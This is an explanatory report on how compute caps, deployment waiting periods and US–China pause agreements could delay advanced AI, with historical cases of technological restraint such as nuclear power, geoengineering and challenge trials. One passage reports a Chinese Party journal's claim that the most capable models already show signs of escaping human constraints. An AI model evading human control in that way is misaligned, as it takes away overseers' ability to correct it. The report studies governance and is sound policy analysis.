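Larsen and Dean describe an example company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. To estimate how a 15% cap would affect it, we need to know how strongly research depends on compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labor includes human and AI researchers.

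Cutting the share from 64% to 15% leaves the company with 23% of its former research compute. If labor stayed the same, software progress would run at 0.23^0.45, or about 52%, of its former speed. In practice labor would fall too, because the AIs doing research run on chips that count toward the cap. At about half speed, a year's worth of progress takes two years, so Larsen and Dean's estimate of a one-year delay is plausible if the intelligence explosion would otherwise be about a year away.

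In the short run, the cap also makes rivals less likely to take the place of a company that adopts it. In another of Larsen and Dean's examples, a company reduces capabilities research to about 20% of its compute and raises the share used to serve customers to 51%. It can then serve more people and earn more from the models it already has. It would start to lose customers only if rivals without a cap released better models.

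### Would companies keep to the rules?

The table assumes full compliance. Amodei's proposed wait applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might try to avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. Lifland assumes that the wait covers every small improvement, which he calls a generous assumption.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a way to close this loophole. A company would compare each new version with the last model that had completed its wait, so small gains would add up until they triggered the rule. It would also send an auditor a short code computed from the model's exact weights, which would fix the date on which the wait began. Only safety testing could use the model before the wait ended, but training could continue. annawang fears that if the rule blocked training too, developers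 would submit fewer versions for testing.

During a waiting period, a company could still run the new model in secret on chips that nobody monitors. Lifland (2026) therefore argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a waiting period requires companies to report how they use their compute and auditors to check the reports.

### How the takeoff model works

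The AI Futures Project's model starts from effective compute. A simulation has four main steps:

1. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute a company needs for an automated coder. A company with this AI would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
2. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the coding and gets better at research taste, the skill of choosing experiments.
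3. Faster research improves algorithms, which raises effective compute and leads to more automation.
4. To test a policy, the forecasters run the simulation with and without the rule and compare the dates. They repeat this with many different assumptions and report the median delay.

The first step is difficult because no automated coder exists yet. The original model relied on METR's time horizon, but the forecasters acknowledge in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows how long a time horizon an automated coder would need. They now prefer coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. They estimate how quickly the gain above 1 is doubling and extend that trend until uplift reaches the level of an automated coder.

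The resulting dates have moved a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. By November, the forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, to arrive during 2027.

An assumption about how fast AI improves at research taste can change the arrival date more than any rule in the table. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the model that divides research taste into two skills. One is predicting which small experiments will work at large scale. The other is judging whether a good test score reflects something of real value, which is harder to train because the feedback is poor. If AI improves at both skills equally fast, top-expert-dominating AI arrives in June 2027. If it improves at the second skill only a sixth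 as fast, the date is February 2029, 20 months later. By comparison, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days delays arrival by 3.5–5 months.

An estimate of a delay can be roughly right even if the predicted date is wrong, because the delay is the difference between two simulations that share the same errors. But not all of those errors would cancel out. If models improve slowly, a two-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, and waiting would have less effect than the table suggests. Both ronbodkin's variant and the original also assume that compute grows by about 180% a year regardless, so neither accounts for investors losing interest during a slowdown.

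Lastly, the model leaves out accidents. Parrack compares pacing AI work to pacing oneself in a long race, and suggests that steadier work could prevent setbacks like OpenAI's. If so, careful companies might lose little time, and a rule might delay arrival by less than the model predicts.

### If the whole United States slowed down

A US law would slow every American developer at once, so customers and engineers couldn't avoid the slowdown by moving from OpenAI to Google. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, so the law would cover about 90% of the two countries' combined total. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues think the US government could impose such a law with almost no preparation, though preparing would make it work better and cost less.

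Replacement could then come only from abroad, and China is the obvious candidate. Estimates of its distance from the US frontier vary:

- *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence of the gap in performance. It was 6% in June, compared with an average of 10–15% over the previous year.
- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state-owned newspaper, put the gap at about 3% in October.
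- Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser.
- Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late November that Chinese models might end up as much as nine months behind, because of US export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

The percentages don't convert into months. If two models both score near a test's maximum, the gap between their scores is small even if one got there much later. Comparisons of released models also miss anything companies keep private.

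A lead of four to nine months would not last long if American developers stopped completely and Chinese ones carried on. But the American developers could slow down a lot before losing their lead, because they have many more chips. Parrack estimates that a leading US company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The US company would need only 29% of its compute to match the Chinese company's speed.

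Under the 15% cap, Larsen and Dean's example company would keep 23% of its research compute. By Parrack's estimate, its research would be about 10% slower than that of a Chinese company that used 64% of its compute for research. At that rate, the company would lose a six-month lead in about five years.

This assumes that the Chinese company can't copy or steal anything and gets no more chips. Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its chips in one project while US companies had to compete separately, or if export controls failed. In either case, American developers would have less room to slow down.

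### Would China slow down too?

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. How much China would slow depends on how much of its companies' progress comes from the United States.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into two parts. The homegrown part comes from China's own chips, researchers and data. The rest comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research, among other routes. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the current gap matters less than the gap that would remain if American developers slowed down.

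Suppose American developers make one unit of progress a month. Chinese developers make *h* units a month on their own and also close a fraction *c* of the gap each month by copying. The gap is stable when *h* + *c* × gap = 1. It is four units if *h* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.1, but also if both are 0.2, so measuring only the gap would not distinguish these cases.

They lead to different results if the United States cuts its speed in half:

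- **If China mostly relies on its own work (*h* = 0.6):** Chinese developers keep making at least 0.6 units a month against the American 0.5, and they take the lead after about 16 months.
- **If China mostly copies (*h* = 0.2):** Chinese developers slow down as they run out of things to copy. They settle at the American speed, 1.5 units behind.

Advanced AI arrives much later in both cases. A milestone that American developers would have reached in two years at full speed takes about three and a half years in the first case and four in the second. Even when China overtakes the United States, the milestone arrives later because China's homegrown progress is slower than American progress was before the slowdown.

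The fear of losing to China is therefore mainly a worry about who builds advanced AI first. It would support a fixed arrival date only if Chinese developers could sustain the current American pace on their own. China's top models have done well on some tests. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 reached first place in a global ranking for coding agents, according to the July report on Bloomberg Intelligence's figures. But such results don't show how much of a model's skill came from distillation. China might also respond to an American slowdown by spending more, which would raise *h*.

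Theft could matter more than any of this. Parrack warns that the American lead isn't real if another country can take it overnight by stealing a model's weights, and says that the leading companies are not on track to protect themselves against a government. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. In that case, hurrying would make advanced AI arrive sooner in both countries, and spending a few months on security could protect more of the American lead than the delay would lose.

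## Could governments acting together delay it, and would the delay last?

If the United States slowed down alone, Chinese developers would eventually catch up, so a delay of many years needs at least two governments. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries paused but did not restrict developers elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Superintelligence would take longer, because that developer would still have to advance beyond today's frontier to build it.

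### A slowdown until 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a scenario called Plan A. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments step in and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two governments don't trust each other, so the plan depends on knowing where the chips are. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, describes three steps:

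1. The governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for giant data centers. The forecasters expect to find 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips into licensed data centers that the other country's auditors can inspect. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to get ready.

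Companies could still train and sell AI, but only below a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the countries make their deal in 2029, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. Other countries could join in exchange for access to AI and a share of the wealth, but the plan doesn't depend on them because they have too few chips to do much alone.

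Plan A would delay superintelligence much more than transformative AI. In the scenario, AI can do most white-collar jobs by the mid-2030s and the economy more than doubles in some years, which would already be a bigger change than the industrial revolution. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers think people can slow superintelligence down but not stave it off. They think governments can choose the decade in which it arrives.

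### A halt with no fixed end

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Their draft agreement is much stricter. It limits the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train a model:

- **Above 10²⁴ operations:** Nobody may train the model.
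- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴:** The developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- **Below 10²²:** Anyone may train the model without permission.

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could train another model that way if governments set a lower limit. People could still use existing models.

Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored data center. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, together they would reach the lower threshold in a week and the upper one in about two years.

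Limits on chips aren't enough if methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit could match one that would have needed 81 times as much compute at the start. A single invention can also bring a large gain. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

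The research ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because a good idea can be written down in a notebook. But Gundlach and colleagues argue that the best methods show their value only at large scale, and if that is right, the chip limits would help.

The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country by offering access to AI infrastructure and threatening sanctions. If a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, members could go beyond sanctions and disrupt the project. The halt could last decades. Before lifting it, governments might require a record of solving alignment problems over many years and broad agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence.

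Unlike Plan A, this draft agreement would delay transformative AI itself, because Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before AI can automate AI research. In November 2025, they thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. But they warned that once AI could do a substantial share of AI development, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. By late 2026, AI was doing a large share of AI research, so the draft may already need the more invasive controls it was meant to avoid.

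### How much of a one-year pause would survive?

A pause in AI research doesn't necessarily stop chip factories. If they keep running, developers will have more compute when the pause ends than when it began (a "compute overhang") and can use it to make up some of the lost time.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) compares a developer that starts late with one that never paused. As in Gan's model of competing companies, going from an automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI at full speed takes 18 months, and compute quadruples every year whether or not the developer pauses. Research speeds up as models improve and also rises with the square root of research compute. A developer that waits a year can therefore do research twice as fast, at any given level of capability, as one that never paused.

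Suppose a one-year pause begins as soon as the automated coder arrives. How much later does top-expert-dominating AI arrive?

1. Without a pause, research capacity doubles every 12 months. The total over 18 months is proportional to 2^(18/12) − 1, or about 1.83.
2. After a pause, the developer needs the same total. If it resumes with *g* times its original capacity, it needs *T* months, where *g* × (2^(*T*/12) − 1) = 1.83.
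3. Solving for *T* gives *T* = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83/*g*).
4. The milestone arrives 12 + *T* months after the automated coder instead of 18, so the delay is *T* − 6 months.

The table assumes that compute goes back to quadrupling each year once the pause ends.

| Compute during the one-year pause | Research capacity afterward | Time needed after the pause | Delay that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Unchanged | 18 months | 12 months |
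| Doubles | 1.4 times | 14.4 months | 8.4 months |
| Quadruples | 2 times | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |

A one-year pause delays the final milestone by a full year if chip production stops, but by less than six months if production continues at the pace Gan assumes. More of the delay lasts if the pause begins later, because the developer has less work left in which to catch up. If the pause starts a year after the automated coder arrives, it delays the final milestone by 9.3 months even if compute quadruples.

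An overhang can't cancel a long pause, because it saves at most the 18 months that the remaining work would have taken. After a five-year pause with compute quadrupling every year, the remaining work would take about one month by the formula, and the milestone would still arrive 43 months late. The actual work would take longer, since large training runs last for months, but it could still happen very fast, a risk the AI Futures Project has warned about. Gan notes that Nick Bostrom also lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire.

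Governments could avoid the rush by limiting how much compute goes to research after the pause. In Gan's model, a developer that normally uses half its compute for capabilities research can start a year late, use only an eighth, and go through the same stages at the original speed. Every milestone then arrives exactly a year late, even though chip production continued during the pause. A longer pause requires a tighter limit. After five years, the developer could use only about 0.05% of its compute for research, and a small amount of cheating would make a large difference.

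If investors lost patience during the pause and companies ordered fewer chips, the overhang would be smaller and the delay longer.

### How long would two rivals keep their promise?

Growing compute also makes a joint pause harder to maintain. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind. As in the model by tilmanr and Schaeffer, the follower does its own research and also copies the leader, which here closes about 10.6% of the gap each month. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

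In a joint pause, both countries stop research and the gap between them stays the same. But they keep adding computers, so a country that secretly resumes research can move faster than it could have at the start. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated on the first day, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover the cheating and respond.

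Let *w* be that time in months, and let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a cheat. The chance of exposure in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Let *C* be the value of the agreement to a country before it pays for monitoring, *B* the value of cheating successfully, and *R* the value of an open race, which is also what a cheat gets if the other side finds out and resumes work. An agreement has to pass two tests:

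1. Honesty has to be worth at least as much as the gamble on cheating. This requires *mw* ≥ ln[(*B* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)].
2. Monitoring can't cost more than the country gains by avoiding a race. If each unit of *m* costs *k*, this requires *km* ≤ *C* − *R*.

Gan sets *C* at 2.5, *B* at 3.2, *R* at 1 and *k* at 27. The countries can then accept at most 0.056 exposures a month, and at that rate *w* has to be at least 6.9 months. From about month 19, the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, so the agreement is no longer worth keeping. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until about month 32 of a planned 36, but the countries never sign if it costs twice as much.

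The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured how much governments would give up to avoid a race. The mechanism is more convincing than the dates. It also suggests that stopping chip production would help in two ways. More of the delay would remain after the pause ended, and in Gan's model the follower would still need 12 months to catch up, however long the pause had lasted.

A pause is harder when the two sides are nearly equal. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too quick for an agreement at Gan's baseline monitoring cost. An agreement might therefore be easier to keep while the United States has many more chips than China.

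Plan A includes a five-year pause, but the stock of chips keeps growing during it, partly because everyone's income comes from a dividend tied to compute. The plan's main protection is that nearly all the chips would be in data centers that both sides can inspect. Plan A calculates that a secret project using the 1.5% of chips that are unaccounted for would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

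But a country could also throw out the inspectors and use all its chips openly. The other side would know immediately, yet might have only months to respond. The plan in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* deliberately creates "mutually assured compute destruction", a name that suggests each side could destroy the other's chips. Scher and colleagues considered having governments scrap existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it so that people could keep using today's AI.

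### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by late 2026

The United States and China had begun to talk about AI risks, but they had not agreed to limit anything. Xi Jinping visited Washington on September 23–25, and both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

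Progress was slow after that. On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep them under human oversight. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) adds that the governments intended to share their best methods for testing models.

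A hotline between governments doesn't itself delay AI, but it might make a later agreement easier, because governments that can't exchange warnings are unlikely to let each other inspect their data centers. Scher and colleagues also propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions later.

ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Donald Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi Jinping said that it must develop under human control. In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most capable models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, called this the strongest language on existential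 risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay shows that Chinese officials can discuss the danger openly, but it doesn't commit China to a pause.

China might have a strategic reason to agree. Astral Codex Ten argues that China is behind, so a deal that enforced a tie would improve its position. The United States has more to lose, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead. An American government would probably have to believe that winning the race was itself dangerous, and Trump had given little sign of believing this.

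Lifland thinks the United States should pause first, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate either Plan A or the draft by Scher and colleagues. If China insisted on racing, American developers would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. This offers some protection if the talks fail, but the first pause would use up part of a lead that is only months long.

### Is a joint pause infeasible or undesirable?

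Amodei opposes a pause because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not do so safely. His first reason is a strong objection to an American pause that China ignores. It is a weaker objection to a joint pause, which would stop China too unless China cheated.

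Lifland disagrees mainly with Amodei's belief that companies can build AI safely. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help, so he wants many years of delay. If Amodei is right, most of those years would add little safety and would postpone the benefits.

According to Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a short pause makes people safer if a month of safety research reduces the danger still ahead by more than the danger of leaving current models in use for that month. This assumes that the developer afterward continues exactly as it would have done without the pause.

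Using Gan's figure of a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, pausing for a month at the start while safety research continues at its usual rate reduces that chance by about three percentage points. If the chance were 10%, the same pause would reduce it by less than one point. Waiting stops helping about 16 months into the 18-month period, because by then the existing models are dangerous and little of the risk lies ahead. If safety research achieves nothing, waiting under this rule only adds danger. The rule also leaves out what people lose by getting the benefits later.

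Governments would also have to define what they were pausing. Inspectors can fairly easily count the operations used to train a model, but a fixed limit on them would allow more capable AI every year as methods improve. A limit on capabilities, as in Plan A, is closer to what people are worried about, but METR already finds capabilities difficult to measure. To enforce a limit on capabilities research, inspectors would have to distinguish it from safety research, although the same experiment can serve both. Countries that agreed in principle to slow down could argue for years about what would count as slowing down.

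### Could a pause last too long?

Bostrom has worried that temporary restraint could become permanent, and the draft by Scher and colleagues shows how that might happen. Researchers may never agree that they can align superintelligence, and a government that likes having control over chips and research could keep asking for more evidence. Scher and colleagues admit that officials could abuse these powers, but they think a race is more likely to put unchecked power in a few people's hands.

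Plan A reduces the risk of a permanent halt by aiming for a restart in 2040. Its supporters worry more that the agreement would collapse early, as several arms control treaties have. Astral Codex Ten also argues that a very long delay would leave people exposed to nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers that AI might help prevent. On this view, the best delay would last decades at most.

Cheaper computing would make a permanent halt difficult. Suppose a dangerous model costs $100 million to train today. If chip performance per dollar keeps growing by a factor of 1.49 a year, the same training run will cost $500,000 in about 13 years, even with no better methods. If methods also improve threefold each year, the cost will fall that far in about three and a half years. Inspectors can find a data center that uses as much electricity as a city, but they would struggle to find every room with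 half a million dollars' worth of chips. To keep the halt going, governments would have to stop chips from improving or monitor ordinary computers as well.

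## Which valuable technologies were delayed or abandoned?

A permanent halt to advanced AI would be difficult to maintain, but people have held back other valuable technologies for decades. Technological restraint means deciding to delay, limit or give up a technology that someone had reason to want. In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly have fallen on others. By this standard, a company that drops a product because it would lose money hasn't shown restraint.

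Jeffrey Heninger studied three cases for the project. The value figures come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* and are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Technology | Value given up |
|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine trials that infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for COVID-19 |

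These figures measure the value society lost, but a company is tempted only by the money it could make. Rick Korzekwa, who summarized the three studies in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), considers this difference the biggest reason to doubt that the studies show strong resistance to temptation. He thinks the real temptation could have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

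### Nuclear power

Companies have been able to build commercial nuclear reactors since the 1950s, but governments have treated them very differently. France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, while Italy had closed all four of its reactors by 1990.

*Resisted Technological Temptation* (Heninger, AI Impacts, 2023) describes how Italian voters rejected nuclear power in two referendums. In 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, 70–80% of voters took the anti-nuclear side on each of three questions. A government elected in 2008 said the 1987 result had cost the country more than €50 billion and planned new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Meanwhile, Italy became one of Europe's largest consumers of electricity from its neighbors' reactors, according to *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear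 energy* (Zampano, 2026).

Italy began to reverse that refusal in 2026. On September 23, its Senate gave final approval, by 81 votes to 51, to a law that gives the government 12 months to write rules on licensing, safety, waste and sites for new reactors. The law doesn't authorize construction, so Italy still had no operating nuclear power plants at the end of the year.

After Fukushima, Angela Merkel's government decided to phase out Germany's working nuclear reactors, and the last ones closed in April 2023. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of the country's reactors added $1.6 billion in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage each year, and caused 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution. The estimated benefit of avoiding accidents and nuclear waste was only about $0.2 billion a year. The owners had already paid to build the plants, so the phase-out is hard to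 explain as a way to avoid a poor investment.

The American case is less clear, because no national law banned reactors. Local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s, and the antinuclear movement spread. Federal regulators tightened safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The United States has completed only two reactors begun after 1978, both started in 2013 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. In May 2025, President Trump ordered regulators to speed up licensing.

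### Did regulation make American reactors ten times as expensive?

Korzekwa writes that safety oversight raised American construction costs tenfold. Heninger's ninefold figure is close to that, but it compares costs in two periods, so it reflects everything that changed between them, including management, wages and designs, and not only regulation. Longer construction also adds interest costs, whatever caused the delay.

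Other work supports a large effect but not a particular number. Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* blames regulation for much of the increase. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually favors less regulation, is more cautious. It accepts that changing rules forced builders to redo work, but says the effects of regulation are hard to separate from those of poor management and design choices. Some rules also followed accidents, such as a 1975 cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

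In a 2020 study, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that more than half of the increase in American reactor costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. Regulation may also have raised soft costs, since inspections and paperwork create work for supervisors, but these findings make it hard to attribute the whole increase in reactor costs to regulators.

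South Korea also regulates its reactors, but builds them for about a quarter of the American cost. If the United States matched South Korea in every way, its costs would fall about fourfold, and only part of that would come from changing the rules. *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022) reports that building times rose in Western countries but stayed short and stable in East Asia, and links this partly to the powers of local governments. Regulation probably raised American costs substantially, but the tenfold figure is better read as the total increase from all causes.

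Heninger's own estimate of the value given up uses the fourfold gap:

1. American nuclear electricity costs about $150 per megawatt-hour, and construction accounts for 80% of that, or $120.
2. At South Korean prices, construction would cost $30, which brings the total to $60.
3. Heninger assumes that this would be about $20 cheaper than coal and roughly the same price as natural gas.
4. Replacing coal for 20% of American electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours, would save $16 billion a year.

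A utility that could burn gas would save almost nothing by building reactors instead. Society would gain more, because replacing that much gas would prevent about 2,000 early deaths a year, and replacing coal would prevent about 20,000. But utilities don't earn money by preventing deaths, so even cheap reactors might have looked like a poor investment to an American utility with access to cheap gas.

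### How building less kept reactors expensive

Manufacturers usually get better at making something as they make more of it. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time total capacity doubles. If the first units cost *C* and the learning rate is *L*, the cost after *n* doublings is *C* × (1 − *L*)ⁿ.

Lang (2016) estimated that the American learning rate for nuclear power was 23% until about 1970 and −94% afterward, meaning that costs rose. After three doublings of cumulative capacity, a reactor that initially cost $1 billion would cost $0.46 billion at the first rate and $7.3 billion at the second. *Forgone benefits of disruption to nuclear power since late-1960's* (Lang, 2017) concludes that nuclear power could have cost about 10% of what it does now and prevented up to 10 million deaths between 1980 and 2015.

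This projection is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that early progress would have continued for half a century. Nuclear power also looked cheaper than it was in the mid-1960s, because General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen reactors at fixed prices and lost money on them.

A lack of building can't explain why reactor costs first rose, because utilities were still adding capacity quickly in the 1970s, but it helps explain why costs stayed high. When orders stopped, experienced workers retired, suppliers left the business and engineers had fewer chances to try new designs. The builders of the Vogtle reactors had to relearn much of what earlier workers had known. They finished in 2024, about seven years late, and the project cost more than $30 billion instead of the planned $14 billion. Restricting the use of reactors had slowed their development, and their high cost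 then gave utilities another reason not to build them.

### Solar geoengineering

The most discussed kind of solar geoengineering would put tiny reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, as large volcanic eruptions do. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger estimates the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. On those figures, each dollar spent would return between $100 and $10,000.

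Both figures are open to dispute. *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* (Horton and Irvine, SRM360, 2024) estimates that cooling the planet by 1°C would take about 12 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year. Aircraft would have to release it about 20 kilometers up, but most can't fly above 13. A government would need hundreds of specially designed aircraft, at least two decades to prepare and tens of billions of dollars a year. According to The Debrief, researchers at Columbia University think most models underestimate the practical difficulties. The benefit estimate depends on how much damage warming would do and on whether geoengineering would disrupt rainfall.

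The world could still gain from geoengineering at Horton and Irvine's higher cost, but a country acting alone might not. Heninger estimates that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year after paying for the program, but that gain would disappear if the program cost $20–30 billion more than Heninger assumed. Oil companies would gain little, and a coastal city could build flood defenses for the same price or less. Geoengineering was therefore a doubtful investment for most of those who could pay for it, even if it would have been an excellent one for humanity.

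Restraint is easier to see in research, which costs far less. Before 2006, scientists treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers on it a year. That year Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, published an essay arguing for research, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year.

Outdoor experiments remained difficult. In 2015, Harvard researchers began planning to release a small amount of chalk dust from a balloon to see how it spread and reflected light. Their first flight, planned for Sweden in June 2021, would have released no particles. The Harvard Crimson reported that the Swedish Space Corporation suspended even this flight under pressure from the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region. The Salata Institute's *An Update on SCoPEx* reports that the team had suspended its work by August 2023 and its leader later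 abandoned the experiment.

Opponents of geoengineering fear that research on it will make people less willing to cut emissions, and they object that nobody has shown it to be safe. Korzekwa points out that evidence on safety is missing partly because opponents have blocked the experiments that could provide it. As with reactors, restraint has made one of the objections to the technology harder to resolve.

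It is less clear how much restraint has delayed use. AI Impacts dates the resistance to 1974, when geoengineering was a new proposal. But even if a government had ordered the aircraft as soon as Crutzen broke the taboo in 2006, preparation would have taken two decades, until about 2026. So far, the world has mainly missed out on knowledge. If governments want to cool the planet in the 2030s, they may already need to have started preparing.

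By the end of 2026, nobody had tried to cool the planet on a large scale, but resistance to research was weakening. Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* describes a British program that will spend £57 million on 26 projects, including a few small outdoor experiments. An American start-up, Make Sunsets, has released about 0.1 tons of sulfur dioxide from balloons, far too little to affect the climate. Hiar's *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (2026) reports that another company, Stardust, has raised $75 million and hopes to earn billions. In October, more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a summit on deliberate climate intervention, which Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes as a sign that the field is becoming more open.

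Many American state legislators, however, are trying to restrict geoengineering. University of Houston Law Center's *New UH Law Center Report Offers Safe Permitting Model* (2026) counts 133 bills against geoengineering, weather modification or both in 38 states since 2023. Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana have passed bans. Legal bans are replacing the informal taboo among scientists, and a single prominent researcher can't lift them by publishing an essay.

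### Trials that infect volunteers

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect a few dozen healthy volunteers and can learn within weeks whether a vaccine protects them. An ordinary vaccine trial takes longer because researchers vaccinate thousands of people and wait to see who falls ill. Challenge trials date back to at least 1796, when Edward Jenner gave an eight-year-old boy cowpox and then exposed him to smallpox.

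The largest missed opportunity may have been challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that they would have brought licensing forward by one to eight months and saved 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life. If each person who died lost about ten years of life, earlier vaccines would have saved roughly 70,000 to 580,000 people, which overlaps with AI Impacts' range. The group's figure of $1–10 trillion is less certain, and Korzekwa's summary gives only "billions or trillions".

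The restraint came from medical ethics and the committees that enforce it. American researchers need approval from an institutional review board. Congress set up this system in 1974 after the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Korzekwa argues that the boards' incentives are lopsided, because people blame a board when a volunteer dies in a trial it approved but not when patients die because a vaccine arrived late.

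Challenge trials might have saved less time than their supporters hoped. Researchers first had to produce a suitable strain of the virus and find a safe dose, when doctors had no reliable treatment. A trial of a few dozen young volunteers couldn't have shown how well a vaccine protected the elderly or revealed rare side effects, so regulators would still have wanted a large safety trial.

The companies also had little reason to fight for such trials. Korzekwa doubts that Pfizer or Moderna could have collected the value of an earlier launch, because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly. Most of the benefit would have gone to the public. The clearest refusal therefore came from governments and review boards, which are supposed to consider public health.

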